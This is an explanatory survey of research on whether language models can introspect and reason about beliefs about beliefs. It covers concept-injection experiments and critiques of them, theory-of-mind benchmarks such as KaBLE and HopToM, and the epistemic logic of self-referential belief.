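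The researchers then tested whether models could report these scores. They divided the scores for each answer into three groups, such as low, medium and high. They showed the model 30 examples labelled with the correct group, then asked it to label new ones. This kind of test is called neurofeedback, after experiments in which people see a readout of their own brain activity. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. When the researchers injected the pattern for the false answer, the models also predicted that the false answer would be stronger and the true one weaker.

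If these predictions came from the activations themselves, a model would have some access to how strongly it leaned towards Paris, which would be much closer to a belief about a belief than detecting dust would be.

### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues looked for other explanations of both the neurofeedback test and concept injection. They require both privileged access and second-order computation. A test can't show privileged access if clues in the input are enough to pass it. In second-order computation, the model represents something about one of its own representations, for example that its answer was a guess.

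The second condition is harder to test because everything a language model does uses its activations. A model that judges whether a film review is positive relies on an internal representation of the review's tone, but nobody would call this introspection. Singh and colleagues compare introspection to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain and act on descriptions of those values.

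They also describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule might detect injections reliably, and its reports would be grounded, but it wouldn't represent anything about the model's thoughts. High accuracy alone therefore can't show that a model meets the second condition.

### Predicting the scores from two names

Singh and colleagues re-examined the neurofeedback test by training a simple classifier to predict the same groups of Belief Dominance scores. Its only input was two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome", represented by the numbers the model assigns to those words before its first layer. The classifier therefore had no access to the false claim in the prompt or to anything the model had computed about the question.

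| | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model predicting its own scores | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| The classifier that sees two names | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |

The classifier did at least as well in every case. Singh and colleagues suspect that it relied on how common the names are, because models recall facts about familiar things better and their answers about them are harder to change. Confidence can also reflect how familiar a name is instead of what the model remembers.

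The comparison shows that the models could have scored as well as they did without any access to their own states, which is enough to undermine the test as evidence of introspection. It doesn't show that the models were using the names, because the classifier had the advantage of learning from up to 450 examples, while the models saw only 30.

The injection experiment doesn't show that the model observes its own leanings either. If a model predicts the scores from the names, injecting the pattern for "Rome" will disturb that calculation too, so the prediction will change in the right direction even without self-observation.

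Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier test by Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in which models had to predict labels that came from a probe of their own activations. The probe separated harmless actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her, from wrong ones, such as telling her that you hate her. A model could therefore predict the labels just by judging the actions. Singh and colleagues retrained the probe on randomly shuffled labels, so that it measured an arbitrary pattern in the activations. The models' accuracy then fell almost to what they would have achieved by always giving the more common label.

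This second result is weaker evidence against introspection, because a model might have access only to states that mean something to it, just as a person can report being hungry but not the activity of a random set of brain cells.

### Mistaking a prompt for an injection

Concept injection avoids the first problem, because nothing in the input shows whether a concept was injected. But Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. A model could therefore pass by detecting anything unusual.

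They separated the two by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which they used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. This made the model's state unusual without any injection.

Lindsey's basic result held for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which detected injected thoughts at a fair rate and gave few false alarms in ordinary trials. But both also often reported an injected thought in the gaslight trials. This error is partly understandable, because the prompt had changed their state and the only other option was to say that nothing had happened.

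The researchers therefore added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama did little better than chance and too often chose the option for altered activations. Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened, whatever the researchers had done. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three.

These results fit well with Macar's circuit and Lederman and Mahowald's apple results. In all of them, the models respond to a disturbance but seem to have little information about it. Singh and colleagues claim that success in the original experiment isn't evidence that models monitor their own activations. They don't conclude that models can't introspect, and they think training could probably teach models to distinguish injections from prompts.

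### What the defenders can reply

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that they never claimed to have found second-order monitoring. They define introspection as accurate reports that depend on an internal state and that outsiders couldn't make without special access, and their results fit that definition. They also found that random noise of the same size as a concept vector had almost no effect on the answers, so the model doesn't react to just any disturbance. Lindsey found that random vectors could trigger reports in Claude, but they had to be much larger, and even then they did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

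A second reply is that a system can monitor its own state without knowing what caused it. A person can notice that their heart is racing without knowing whether coffee or fear is the cause. Singh and colleagues accept this point in a footnote. So a model that confuses a prompt with an injection may still be introspecting, but its reports that someone has altered its activations are unreliable.

Other experiments by Lindsey provide the best evidence that Claude does more than detect oddities. In one, Claude read a sentence while Lindsey injected an unrelated concept, such as bread, into the activations for that sentence. Lindsey asked Claude either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the Claude models did well above chance, with Opus 4 and 4.1 doing best. They could therefore distinguish the text from the injected concept, which the open models in the gaslight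 experiment failed to do. But the tasks are quite different, because Claude only had to name a word or copy a sentence and didn't have to judge where an unusual state came from.

In another experiment, Lindsey made Claude appear to have answered a question with the out-of-place word "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called it an accident. But when Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into its activations before that word, Claude tended to accept the answer as intentional. If Claude were only detecting that something was unusual, it should have found more wrong after the injection. Instead, it seems to have compared the word with its own earlier state, though Lindsey never asked it to look for an injected thought.

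Even this comparison needn't be second-order. A network could check whether a word fits the activations before it the same way it checks whether a word fits the sentence before it, without representing those activations as its own intention. But the comparison still gives Claude a practical form of self-knowledge, because it helps Claude distinguish what it meant to say from words that someone else put in its reply.

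People also disagree about whether we should expect models to introspect. One argument against it, discussed in the comments on *skepticism about introspection in llms*, is that models learn to predict text written by others, so they would gain little from observing themselves. A commenter grants that learning to predict how people describe their thoughts is training in acting, but suggests that if a model's thought processes were already similar enough to ours, the easiest way to imitate introspection might be to introspect. Base models fail at concept injection, which counts against this suggestion because they have been fully trained to predict text and have had no post-training.

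### Open models and closed ones

By late 2026, researchers had tested concept injection on so many models, with so many prompts, that it was hard to see an overall pattern. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), published by the research group Eleos AI, reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models. It tested how far the results could be explained without introspection, and whether models' answers depended on a learned tendency to deny having mental states.

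Shiller calls the results "fairly messy". Other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection, and Shiller concludes that they generally undermine the case for it. This conclusion depends on the assumption that we shouldn't expect current training methods to produce introspection by default. Shiller therefore prefers a simpler explanation when it fits the data about as well. Someone who thought training was likely to produce introspection would find the same data less damaging.

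The assumption seems reasonable for the open models, given how often they say "apple" or mistake a prompt for an injection. It is harder to apply to the most capable closed models. Lindsey's best results came from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Singh and colleagues couldn't rerun the experiment on the model Lindsey used because only Anthropic has access to its activations. Shiller argues that, given the simpler explanations for open models, researchers who do have access must show that their own models are different.

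Anyone who can chat with Claude can do half of the test by telling it that it is obsessed with bread and asking whether it detects an injected thought. The other half requires access to Claude's activations, to inject the concept of bread and see whether Claude can distinguish this from merely being told about it.

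## Can models reason about beliefs about beliefs?

A model can work out what a character in a story believes without having any beliefs about itself. If a model has beliefs at all and concludes that Ben thinks the shop is open, it has a second-order belief, but the belief is about Ben. It can reach that conclusion from the story alone, as any other reader could. Psychologists call this skill theory of mind, the ability to work out what people know, believe and want, and use that to explain or predict what they do.

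Reasoning about other people's beliefs could help a model understand itself. A model that can represent "Ben thinks the shop is open" has the concept of a belief that may be false, and "I think the shop is open" applies the same concept to the model itself. But a test with questions only about Ben can't show whether the model applies the concept to itself.

### One story at three depths

Psychologists test theory of mind in children with the false-belief task. A character sees where an object is put and leaves the room, and then someone moves the object. The child has to say where the character will look for it, and most children answer correctly by age four or five.

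A longer story can test several layers of belief. Suppose Lena puts a spare key in a bowl while Omar and Priya watch. Priya goes out, and Lena and Omar move the key to a drawer together. Omar goes out, and Lena moves it to a shelf. Then Lena goes out, and Tom puts it in his pocket. Nobody finds out what happened while they were away.

| Question | Order | Answer | The event that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
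| Where does Lena think the key is? | First | The shelf | Lena moves it alone |
| Where does Lena think Omar thinks it is? | Second | The drawer | Lena and Omar move it together |
| Where does Lena think Omar thinks Priya thinks it is? | Third | The bowl | All three see it go into the bowl |

Here, a question's order is the number of times someone "thinks" in it. The key is really in Tom's pocket, but that is the wrong answer to all three questions.

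*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) found that GPT-4 did as well as people, or better, on false-belief stories. But a high score on such tests can be misleading. In the same study's test of social blunders, the right answer was always that the speaker hadn't known something, so a model that always assumed ignorance would get a perfect score. Llama 2 70B got a perfect score, and the researchers wrote new items in which the speaker sometimes did know.

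Small changes to a story can also make models fail. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which tested 41 open models, describes this as a common finding. Written reasoning helps. In one altered story from *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), Jake fills a shoe box with toys and writes "Nike shoes" on it himself. A model that relied on the familiar pattern would answer that the label fools Jake, but the paper quotes a model's reasoning that correctly concludes Jake knows what he put inside. In a story about a flower, however, a model called the problem a "classic false belief task" and gave the classic answer, which was wrong. The paper attributes this error to an altered detail that is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene.

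Models have improved a lot on more natural material too. FANToM, a test from 2023, uses conversations that people join and leave. A model passes a scenario only if it correctly answers every question about who believes and knows what. GPT-4 passed 12.3% of scenarios that year. In a partial rerun described in *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, GPT-5.5 passed 67.4%, compared with 87.5% for people in the original study. Some of the remaining errors may be due to mistakes in the test's official answers. In one conversation, Collin describes a family tradition to Elena and later greets Nina as if she were Elena. The model answered that Collin thinks Nina knows about the tradition, which seems reasonable, but the official answer is that he thinks she doesn't.

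### When the user has the false belief

Models had surprising trouble with a much simpler test. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge. Its 13 tasks use the same 1,000 sentences, half true and half altered to be false. In one task, the user says "I believe that p" and asks "Do I believe that p?" The right answer is yes, whether or not p is true.

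Suzgun and his co-authors tested 24 models in the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief* that GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the user's belief was true but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

The models did much better when the believer was someone else. On false beliefs, GPT-4o and later models averaged 62.6% accuracy when the believer was "I" and 95% when it was a person such as "Mary". For third-person beliefs, their accuracy was only 1.6% lower on false beliefs than on true ones, compared with 15.5% lower for older models, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025).

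The "I" in these questions is the user, so the results don't concern a model's beliefs about its own beliefs. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), the senior author James Zou describes telling ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asking what fraction he believes they use. The model explains that this is a myth and doesn't answer the question. The newer models could nearly always represent a false belief when the believer was Mary, so the results don't show that models can't represent false beliefs.

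Zou concludes that models lack a consistent picture of the user. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, offer a simpler explanation, that the models answer a different question, whether p is true. They tested 18 wordings on ten open models. With "I believe", the models were right 28 percentage points less often on false claims than on true ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points, and with "I seriously doubt", the models did 14 points better on false claims. In one example, the user supposed that the First Crusade aimed to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B took the question to be whether this was true and answered no.

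Models checked the facts in 42.9% of the written reasoning that Nguyen and Salim sampled. On false claims, answers that followed this checking were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. To test whether the checking caused the errors, they added a line telling the models that their job was not to check facts. Accuracy on false claims then rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". When they instead told the models to check facts, accuracy fell to 37.2%.

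This is good evidence that much of the problem comes from misunderstanding the task. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because accuracy with "I vaguely remember" reached only 62.0% even with the added line. Newer models weren't reliably better. When a false claim followed "I believe", Gemma 3 27B, from 2025, was right 97% of the time, compared with 85% for Qwen 3.5 27B, from 2026, and 35% for the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading closed models.

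Even if this is only a misunderstanding, it matters to anyone who wants a model to work from what they believe. A tutor, for example, can't correct a student's mistake without knowing what it is. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify...*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School suggests that models should register the user's belief before checking the fact.

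KaBLE also tests recursive knowledge with questions such as "James knows that Mary knows that p. Is it true that p?" Some models, including Gemini 2 Flash, did well on these and others struggled. Dolan reports that models reasoned inconsistently even when they answered correctly. Sometimes they relied on the fact that people can only know what is true, and sometimes they dismissed what James and Mary know as irrelevant.

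These questions mostly test the meaning of "know" rather than reasoning about nested beliefs. If James knows that Mary knows that p, then Mary knows that p, so p is true. A model can give the right answer without considering what James thinks about Mary, or by ignoring both of them and checking whether p is true.

### Questions with more layers than their stories need

The same problem affects tests with deeper questions. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on seven short stories written for the study. The stories describe everyday social situations and come with true-or-false statements about what the characters think, want or feel. The statements range from second to sixth order, counting the reader's own belief as one order. The study compared the models' answers with more than 29,000 responses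 from people in the UK, each to a single statement. GPT-4, tested around the start of 2024, did about as well as the adults overall and better at the sixth order.

But a question can mention many beliefs when its story requires a reader to keep track of only one or two. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, propose a measure called effective order. They split a question into shorter chains of belief, find the latest event that settles each chain, and count the different events:

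effective order = number of different events in {s₁, s₂, ..., sₖ}

Here k is the number of beliefs in the question, and sⱼ is the event that determines the chain of the first j beliefs. In the story about the key, the third-order question has the chains "Lena thinks", "Lena thinks Omar thinks" and "Lena thinks Omar thinks Priya thinks". If we number the first three events in the order they happened, these chains depend on events 3, 2 and 1 respectively, so the effective order is 3.

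In another version of the story, Priya stays to watch the key go into the drawer, and she and Omar leave together before Lena moves it to the shelf. The question is still where Lena thinks Omar thinks Priya thinks the key is, but the answer is now the drawer. The chains depend on events 3, 2 and 2, so the effective order is only 2. A reader could stop at "Lena thinks Omar thinks" and still be right. If all three had also watched the move to the shelf, every chain would depend on that one event, and a reader who ignored the characters' beliefs and remembered only the move would answer correctly.

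You et al. checked how often existing tests have this flaw. For each test, the table shows the share of highest-order questions that need a separate event for every belief.

| Test | Highest order | Share at full effective order |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Second | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | Second | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | Fourth | 2.5% |

In Hi-ToM, 85% of the fourth-order questions had the same answer as a question with fewer nested beliefs or a question about where the object really was.

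They also examined the stories by Street and colleagues. The sixth-order statements had an average effective order of 2, partly because some stories state outright what one character thinks about another's thoughts. People and models judged the same statements, so GPT-4 still matched the adults. But neither score is good evidence that GPT-4 or the adults can follow five or six layers of belief. This audit is less certain than the others because You and colleagues relied on a language model to identify the events.

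They then wrote a new test, HopToM, with 1,000 questions. Each question's effective order equals the number of beliefs it mentions. The table shows the percentage of questions that models answered correctly without extended reasoning.

| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
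| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

Two of the models did slightly better at the fifth order than at the fourth, perhaps because the deepest belief in these stories depends on one of the earliest events, as with the bowl. A model that just names an early location will sometimes be right.

People find these questions hard too. Twenty volunteers got 6.7% of the fourth-order questions right and 11.7% of the fifth-order ones, although they answered questions on only three stories and couldn't reread them.

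The answer format greatly affects some models' scores. On the written stories, Claude Opus 5.5 got 35.2% of the questions right when it had to write its own answer and 89.2% when it could choose from seven options. GPT-6 Sol's score hardly changed. You et al. point out that options can give clues and let a model eliminate wrong answers. But the wrong options came from the same story, and some were answers to a version of the question with fewer nested beliefs, so elimination doesn't seem enough to explain Claude's jump. Claude may be able to follow more nested beliefs than its open-ended score suggests.

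Models often go wrong by answering a shorter version of the question. In Gemma 4 31B, 75% of the wrong answers to fourth-order questions were correct answers to a shorter version, such as "the drawer" when asked about Priya's supposed belief in the original story. When the researchers blocked Gemma's attention to each paragraph in turn, these answers usually depended most on the paragraph that settled the shorter question. So Gemma had often found an event relevant to the wrong chain of beliefs.

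### What a player knows after leaving the room

All of these tests concern someone other than the model. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a text game to compare how well models track what others know with how well they track what they themselves know. To play, the model has to act on this knowledge.

The model is player A, on a team with B against C and D. It gets a description of who puts which objects into which containers and who enters or leaves the room. It is then told which player will have to name the contents of one container. A right answer earns that player's team a point. The model can pass, or it can give up half a point to ask a player what is in the container or to tell a player what is in it.

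In one scenario, C puts an apple in a box, the model's player leaves while the others stay, and the model learns that its player will have to say what is in the box. The model should ask its teammate, B, because someone may have moved the apple while its player was away. If its player stays until the end, the model should pass. In the matching scenarios, B has to answer, and the model should tell B what is in the container only if someone changed the contents while B was out.

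Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, some with written reasoning and some without. Without written reasoning, no model did much better on its own knowledge than the 50% it would get by always making the same move. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both scored exactly 50% on their own knowledge and 98.3% on their teammate's. With reasoning, several recent models did as well on both as the ten people who played. Those people had no special difficulty with their own knowledge.

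In another version, Ackerman gave the models the same scenarios but asked them questions with one-word answers instead of having them choose a move. The figures are averages for six models without reasoning.

| What the model has to say | Correct |
|---|---|
| Whether it knows for certain what is in the container | 61.5% |
| Whether its teammate knows for certain | 95.0% |
| What its teammate believes, when that belief is false | 99.7% |

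The first two figures are the fairest to compare, because both come from yes-or-no questions about what someone knows. The problem wasn't just in choosing a move, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were right about their own knowledge only 52.5% of the time. Oddly, seven weaker models did better, averaging 73.8%.

Having to choose an action did make it harder for models to reason about others' beliefs. The models could nearly always name a teammate's false belief, but similar models averaged only 64.3% when they had to decide whether to correct the teammate. They tended to tell the teammate the answer even when the teammate already had it right.

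*EnactToM* reports a similar gap between answering and acting. On its hard tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of the questions about beliefs correctly but completed only 6.7% of the tasks. However, *EnactToM* chose those tasks partly because leading models fail at them. The gap reversed on the standard tasks, where Gemini-Pro completed 39.2% of the tasks but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly.

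Ackerman concludes that models without reasoning have a specific problem with seeing themselves as a player who can miss things. But a difference in what the scenarios describe could also explain the result. When B has a false belief, the text describes both what B saw and what changed after B left. When the model's own player leaves, the text describes nothing that happens in the room afterwards, so the model has to consider a change the text doesn't mention. Models might find this just as hard for another player. A test could have B leave together with the model's player while C and D stay behind. If models wrongly said that B still knows what is in the box, their problem would be with events the text leaves out rather than with how they see themselves.

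### Self-knowledge or a written record?

Reasoning clearly helps with these tasks, but it could do so by giving a model better access to information it already has or by giving it a written record to work from.

GPT-5's reasoning about the apple suggests the second. The model passed without reasoning, but with reasoning it wrote that the other players had stayed in the room and might have moved things, considered whether B would tell the truth, and decided to ask. Every step was an inference from the scenario and the rules of the game.

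Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, and models got much the same benefit without reasoning. In seven of the more capable models, average accuracy on their own knowledge rose from 53.2% to 91.9%. The list was a strong hint, because it reminded the model that things can happen while it is out of the room. But six of the seven weakest models did not improve consistently across the tasks, so using the information to choose a good move also takes some ability.

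In a study by You and colleagues, records also helped models with deeply nested beliefs. The models recorded who saw each event and who knew that others had seen it, and a short program then looked up the answer in these records. With reasoning switched on, this method raised average accuracy from 60.5% to 83.2% on fourth-order questions and from 57.9% to 85.8% on fifth-order questions. When the researchers supplied perfect records for a sample of 90 questions, the program answered all of them correctly. The program has no beliefs about anyone's beliefs, so a system can answer these questions without having such beliefs.

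Reasoning can also lead a model away from thinking about anyone's mind. In the Moore's paradox experiment by Zheng and colleagues, models relied on a remembered rule, and their answers as speakers were inconsistent with their answers as listeners more often when reasoning was on.

But working from a record doesn't rule out self-knowledge. People also learn what they don't know this way. Someone who has been out of the kitchen for an hour can conclude, without examining her mind, that she doesn't know whether any cake is left. GPT-5's conclusion about the apple is true of GPT-5 itself as well as the character it plays, because the game never describes what happens while the player is away. GPT-5 then acts on the conclusion by asking B, much as McCarthy's trip planner has to recognise what it doesn't know before it will ask a travel agent.

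If the model takes the player to be itself, this is a reasonable case of a belief about its own knowledge. It still isn't privileged access, since any other model could draw the same conclusion from the same text. It also doesn't help with beliefs that don't show up in the text, such as how sure the model is of a fact it learned in training.

There is a little evidence about whether models take the player to be themselves. Models tended to succeed more often when their reasoning called the player "I" than when it called the player "you". This is only a correlation, and it held only up to a point, because models that very often used "I" tended to keep insisting they knew what was in the container. In one of Ackerman's examples, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in the first person and still wrongly passed.

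## What must a language contain to express beliefs about beliefs?

A thermostat can believe that the room is too cold without understanding the concept of "too cold". McCarthy wrote that the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" is "a part of our language, not its". So for an observer to correctly say that a machine has a belief about a belief, the observer's language must have words for that belief, and the machine must have a state that makes the description true.

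### Describing the thermostat as well as the room

Suppose the observer has only three sentences, "The room is too cold", "The room is OK" and "The room is too hot", along with "and", "or" and "not". These are enough to describe the room, but not a thermostat's mistaken belief about it. "The room is OK and the room is too cold" is a contradiction, whereas "The room is OK and the thermostat believes it is too cold" is a useful diagnosis. The observer also can't say that a thermostat with a dead sensor has no belief about whether the room is too cold. "The room is too cold or it isn't" doesn't express this, because it is always true.

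To describe these cases, the observer needs a term for the thermostat, t, and a belief operator, B, which turns any sentence into a longer one:

if φ is a sentence, then Bₜφ ("t believes that φ") is also a sentence

The rule applies to its own results, so the observer can always go one order higher.

| Sentence | Meaning |
|---|---|
| hot | The room is too hot |
| Bₜ hot | The thermostat believes that the room is too hot |
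| BₜBₜ hot | The thermostat believes that it believes that the room is too hot |
| ¬Bₜ hot ∧ ¬Bₜ¬hot | The thermostat has no belief about whether the room is too hot |
| Bₜ(¬Bₜ hot ∧ ¬Bₜ¬hot) | The thermostat believes that it has no belief about this |

Programs that reason in logic need sentences about their own beliefs. In *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, Bolander (2003) describes a robot that has stored the positions of a black, a dotted and a white block. Someone adds a striped block and asks the robot to put it on the dotted one. The robot should ask where the striped block is, but it will do so only if it recognizes that it doesn't know. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) began to design a logical language in which a robot could represent such facts about its own state of mind.

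A robot using the language must also treat one of its terms as referring to itself. McCarthy distinguished four levels of self-awareness, and only the highest includes beliefs about beliefs. The examples here involve a robot that looks after a heating system.

| Level | What the machine has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditions of its own that it can nearly always observe or control | The position of its arm |
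| 2 | A term "I" for a lasting object with properties like those of other objects | "I am in the kitchen" |
| 3 | "I" as one actor among others | "I need the key to get into the boiler room, and so does the plumber" |
| 4 | "Believes", "wants" and "can" applied to "I", with beliefs about the past and the ability to imagine future situations | "I believed that the valve was open" |

McCarthy thought a computer could have a term for itself even if its sensors and motors were spread over many places rather than in a single body.

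### A thermostat with two states

The observer can now write BₜBₜ hot, but this formula is false of McCarthy's thermostat, which has no beliefs about itself. An engineer could add a monitor, a component whose own state registers whether the thermostat's main state is "too cold", "OK" or "too hot". Three conditions would justify treating the monitor's state as a belief about a belief.

The monitor has to track the main state, not the room. It should change when the engineer changes the main state and leaves the room alone, but not when the engineer warms the room and holds the main state fixed. A monitor with its own thermometer would fail this test because it would only give a second reading of the room's temperature.

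The monitor must also be able to be wrong about the main state. If "the monitor" were just another name for the main state, the two could never disagree, and there would be only one belief. A loose wire could leave a separate monitor at "OK" while the main state is "too hot".

| Room | Main state | Monitor | Belief about the room | Belief about the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too hot | Too hot | Too hot | True | True |
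| OK | Too hot | Too hot | False | True |
| Too hot | Too hot | OK | True | False |
| OK | Too hot | OK | False | False |

In the last row the monitor happens to match the room, but it is still wrong, because it is about the main state.

Finally, the monitor has to explain something that the main state doesn't, or McCarthy's criterion of economy would rule out the extra belief. For example, if the monitor has registered "too hot" for six hours with the heating off and snow on the ground, it might switch the thermostat to a spare sensor. The belief that the room is too hot explains why the heating is off, but not why the machine switches sensors.

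This thermostat needs no words. It also needs no symbol for "I", because its monitor is wired only to this thermostat. But each higher order of belief requires another built-in state that tracks the one below it, unless the machine can build such states when it needs them, as people presumably can. An observer only has to add another B to describe the next order.

### The standard logic of belief

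According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, logicians usually interpret operators such as B in terms of possible worlds. An agent believes φ if φ is true in every world that it considers possible. If the dotted block hides the white one from Bolander's robot, some of the worlds the robot considers possible have a white block there and others don't, so it has no belief about whether one is there.

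The most common version has four axioms. *Epistemic logics*, a set of course slides, calls it "the" logic of belief.

| Axiom | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | An agent that believes φ, and believes that φ implies ψ, believes ψ |
| Consistency | ¬(Bφ ∧ B¬φ) | It never believes both φ and its negation |
| Positive introspection | Bφ → BBφ | If it believes φ, it believes that it does |
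| Negative introspection | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | If it doesn't believe φ, it believes that it doesn't |

Closure is implausible for any real system. Since the agent also believes every truth of logic, closure would make it believe everything that follows from its beliefs. Anyone who accepted the basic rules of arithmetic would then believe all their consequences. Bolander notes that closure may be acceptable for implicit belief, which covers whatever an agent's beliefs commit it to, even if the agent hasn't worked it out. Consistency is a reasonable goal, but McCarthy expected that we would sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to people and machines, and he hoped for at least some areas of consistency.

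The introspection axioms are even less realistic. Under positive introspection, a thermostat that believes the room is too hot also believes that it believes this, and so on forever, all by being in a single state. Under negative introspection, a thermostat with no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo would also have to believe that it has none, and the same goes for every other subject on which it has no opinion. People don't meet these standards either. Caie points out in *Paradox and Belief* (2011) that people have some beliefs they wouldn't discover even after a thorough search of their own minds, and some false beliefs about what they believe.

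Caie suggests that many of these limits are "medical in nature, not metaphysical", so an ideal agent might not have them. The four axioms are consistent for a language with only the operator B, but problems arise when the agent can express more.

### Talking about all of one's beliefs at once

An agent can't use the operator B to say, "Some of my beliefs are false." B has to go in front of a particular sentence, and this claim doesn't specify one. The agent needs to say that there is some x such that it believes x and x isn't true. Bolander therefore treats belief as a predicate, which attaches to the name of a sentence as "is red" attaches to the name of an object. A variable such as x can then replace the name.

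In one of Bolander's examples, a software agent called Ole sends two others, Bill and Sue, to look for information about cool jazz. Ole learns that Bill has visited every site Sue has, and concludes that Bill knows everything about cool jazz that Sue does. So Ole can question only Bill and send Sue on another task. The conclusion covers everything Sue knows about cool jazz, including things Ole has never heard of, so Ole couldn't express it with an operator.

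A predicate can also cover every order in a single sentence. With operators, an agent can say that everyone knows the meeting is at noon, or that everyone knows that everyone knows it, but no single sentence covers the endless series. Designers could add a new operator for the series, but Bolander agrees with McCarthy that a machine should be able to introduce such notions without a redesign.

The extra power has a cost. To give sentences names, logicians number them, and a language that includes basic arithmetic can then describe its own sentences. This is enough to construct a sentence about itself. Let A be this phrase with a blank:

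"Filling the blank in ___ with its own name gives a sentence that I do not believe."

Now put the name "A" in the blank:

"Filling the blank in A with its own name gives a sentence that I do not believe."

Filling the blank in A with A's own name gives exactly this sentence, so the sentence amounts to "I do not believe this sentence". Logicians can construct a self-referential sentence in the same way for any property the language can express.

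Self-reference can also arise by accident. Suppose a sentence is "about" the striped block if it contains the block's name, and Bolander's robot knows the sentence "I know nothing about the striped block." That sentence contains the name, so the robot does know something about the block, and its knowledge base becomes inconsistent.

### "I do not believe this sentence"

Call this sentence S. By construction, S is true exactly when the agent doesn't believe S:

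S ↔ ¬BS

Suppose that an agent believes this equivalence and satisfies all four axioms. A proof by Bolander shows that this is impossible:

1. Suppose the agent believes S. It also believes that S implies ¬BS, so by closure it believes ¬BS.
2. By positive introspection, it believes BS as well.
3. Consistency forbids it to believe both BS and ¬BS. So the agent doesn't believe S.
4. By negative introspection, it believes ¬BS.
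5. It also believes that ¬BS implies S, so by closure it believes S.
6. Steps 3 and 5 contradict each other, so no such agent can exist.

More computing power wouldn't help, because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent works. But an agent that lacks any one of these properties can avoid this result. Without negative introspection, for example, the argument stops at step 3 because the agent never notices that it doesn't believe S, even though this makes S true.

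If we read S as "That agent does not believe this sentence", anyone else can believe it without difficulty, but the agent can't believe it correctly, because believing it would make it false. So an outsider can hold at least one true belief about an agent's beliefs that the agent can't, however good its access to its own states.

Replacing belief with degrees of belief doesn't remove the problem. Caie considers a sentence that amounts to "I am not more than 90% sure that this sentence is true". If an agent always knows exactly how sure it is, no degree of belief in this sentence is stable. If it is more than 90% sure, it is certain that the sentence is false, so it should be 0% sure. If it is 90% sure or less, it is certain that the sentence is true, so it should be 100% sure.

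### Montague, Thomason and the ways out

Two earlier results derive a contradiction without assuming negative introspection. Richard Montague showed in 1963 that a predicate for knowledge leads to contradiction under a few natural assumptions. The problem arises with the sentence "I do not know this sentence". If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, since nobody can know a falsehood, and so the agent wouldn't know it. The agent therefore doesn't know the sentence. That is what the sentence means, so we have proved it. But the agent can follow the same proof, and then the agent does know the sentence. Richmond Thomason found a similar contradiction for belief in 1980.

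Bolander presents both results alongside the proof about full introspection. The table shows what each one assumes.

| Assumption about the agent | Montague (knowledge) | Thomason (belief) | Full introspection (belief) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it knows is true | Yes | | |
| It accepts "If I know (or believe) φ, then φ" | Yes | Yes | |
| It accepts basic arithmetic and logic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
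| Consistency | | Yes | Yes |
| Positive introspection | | Yes | Yes |
| Negative introspection | | | Yes |

Thomason's agent believes "If I believe φ, then φ" for every φ. A more modest agent might not trust its own beliefs this way, but it must if it has full introspection and closure. If it believes φ, then by closure it also believes this conditional, which is weaker than φ. If it doesn't believe φ, then by introspection it believes that it doesn't, and the conditional again follows by closure.

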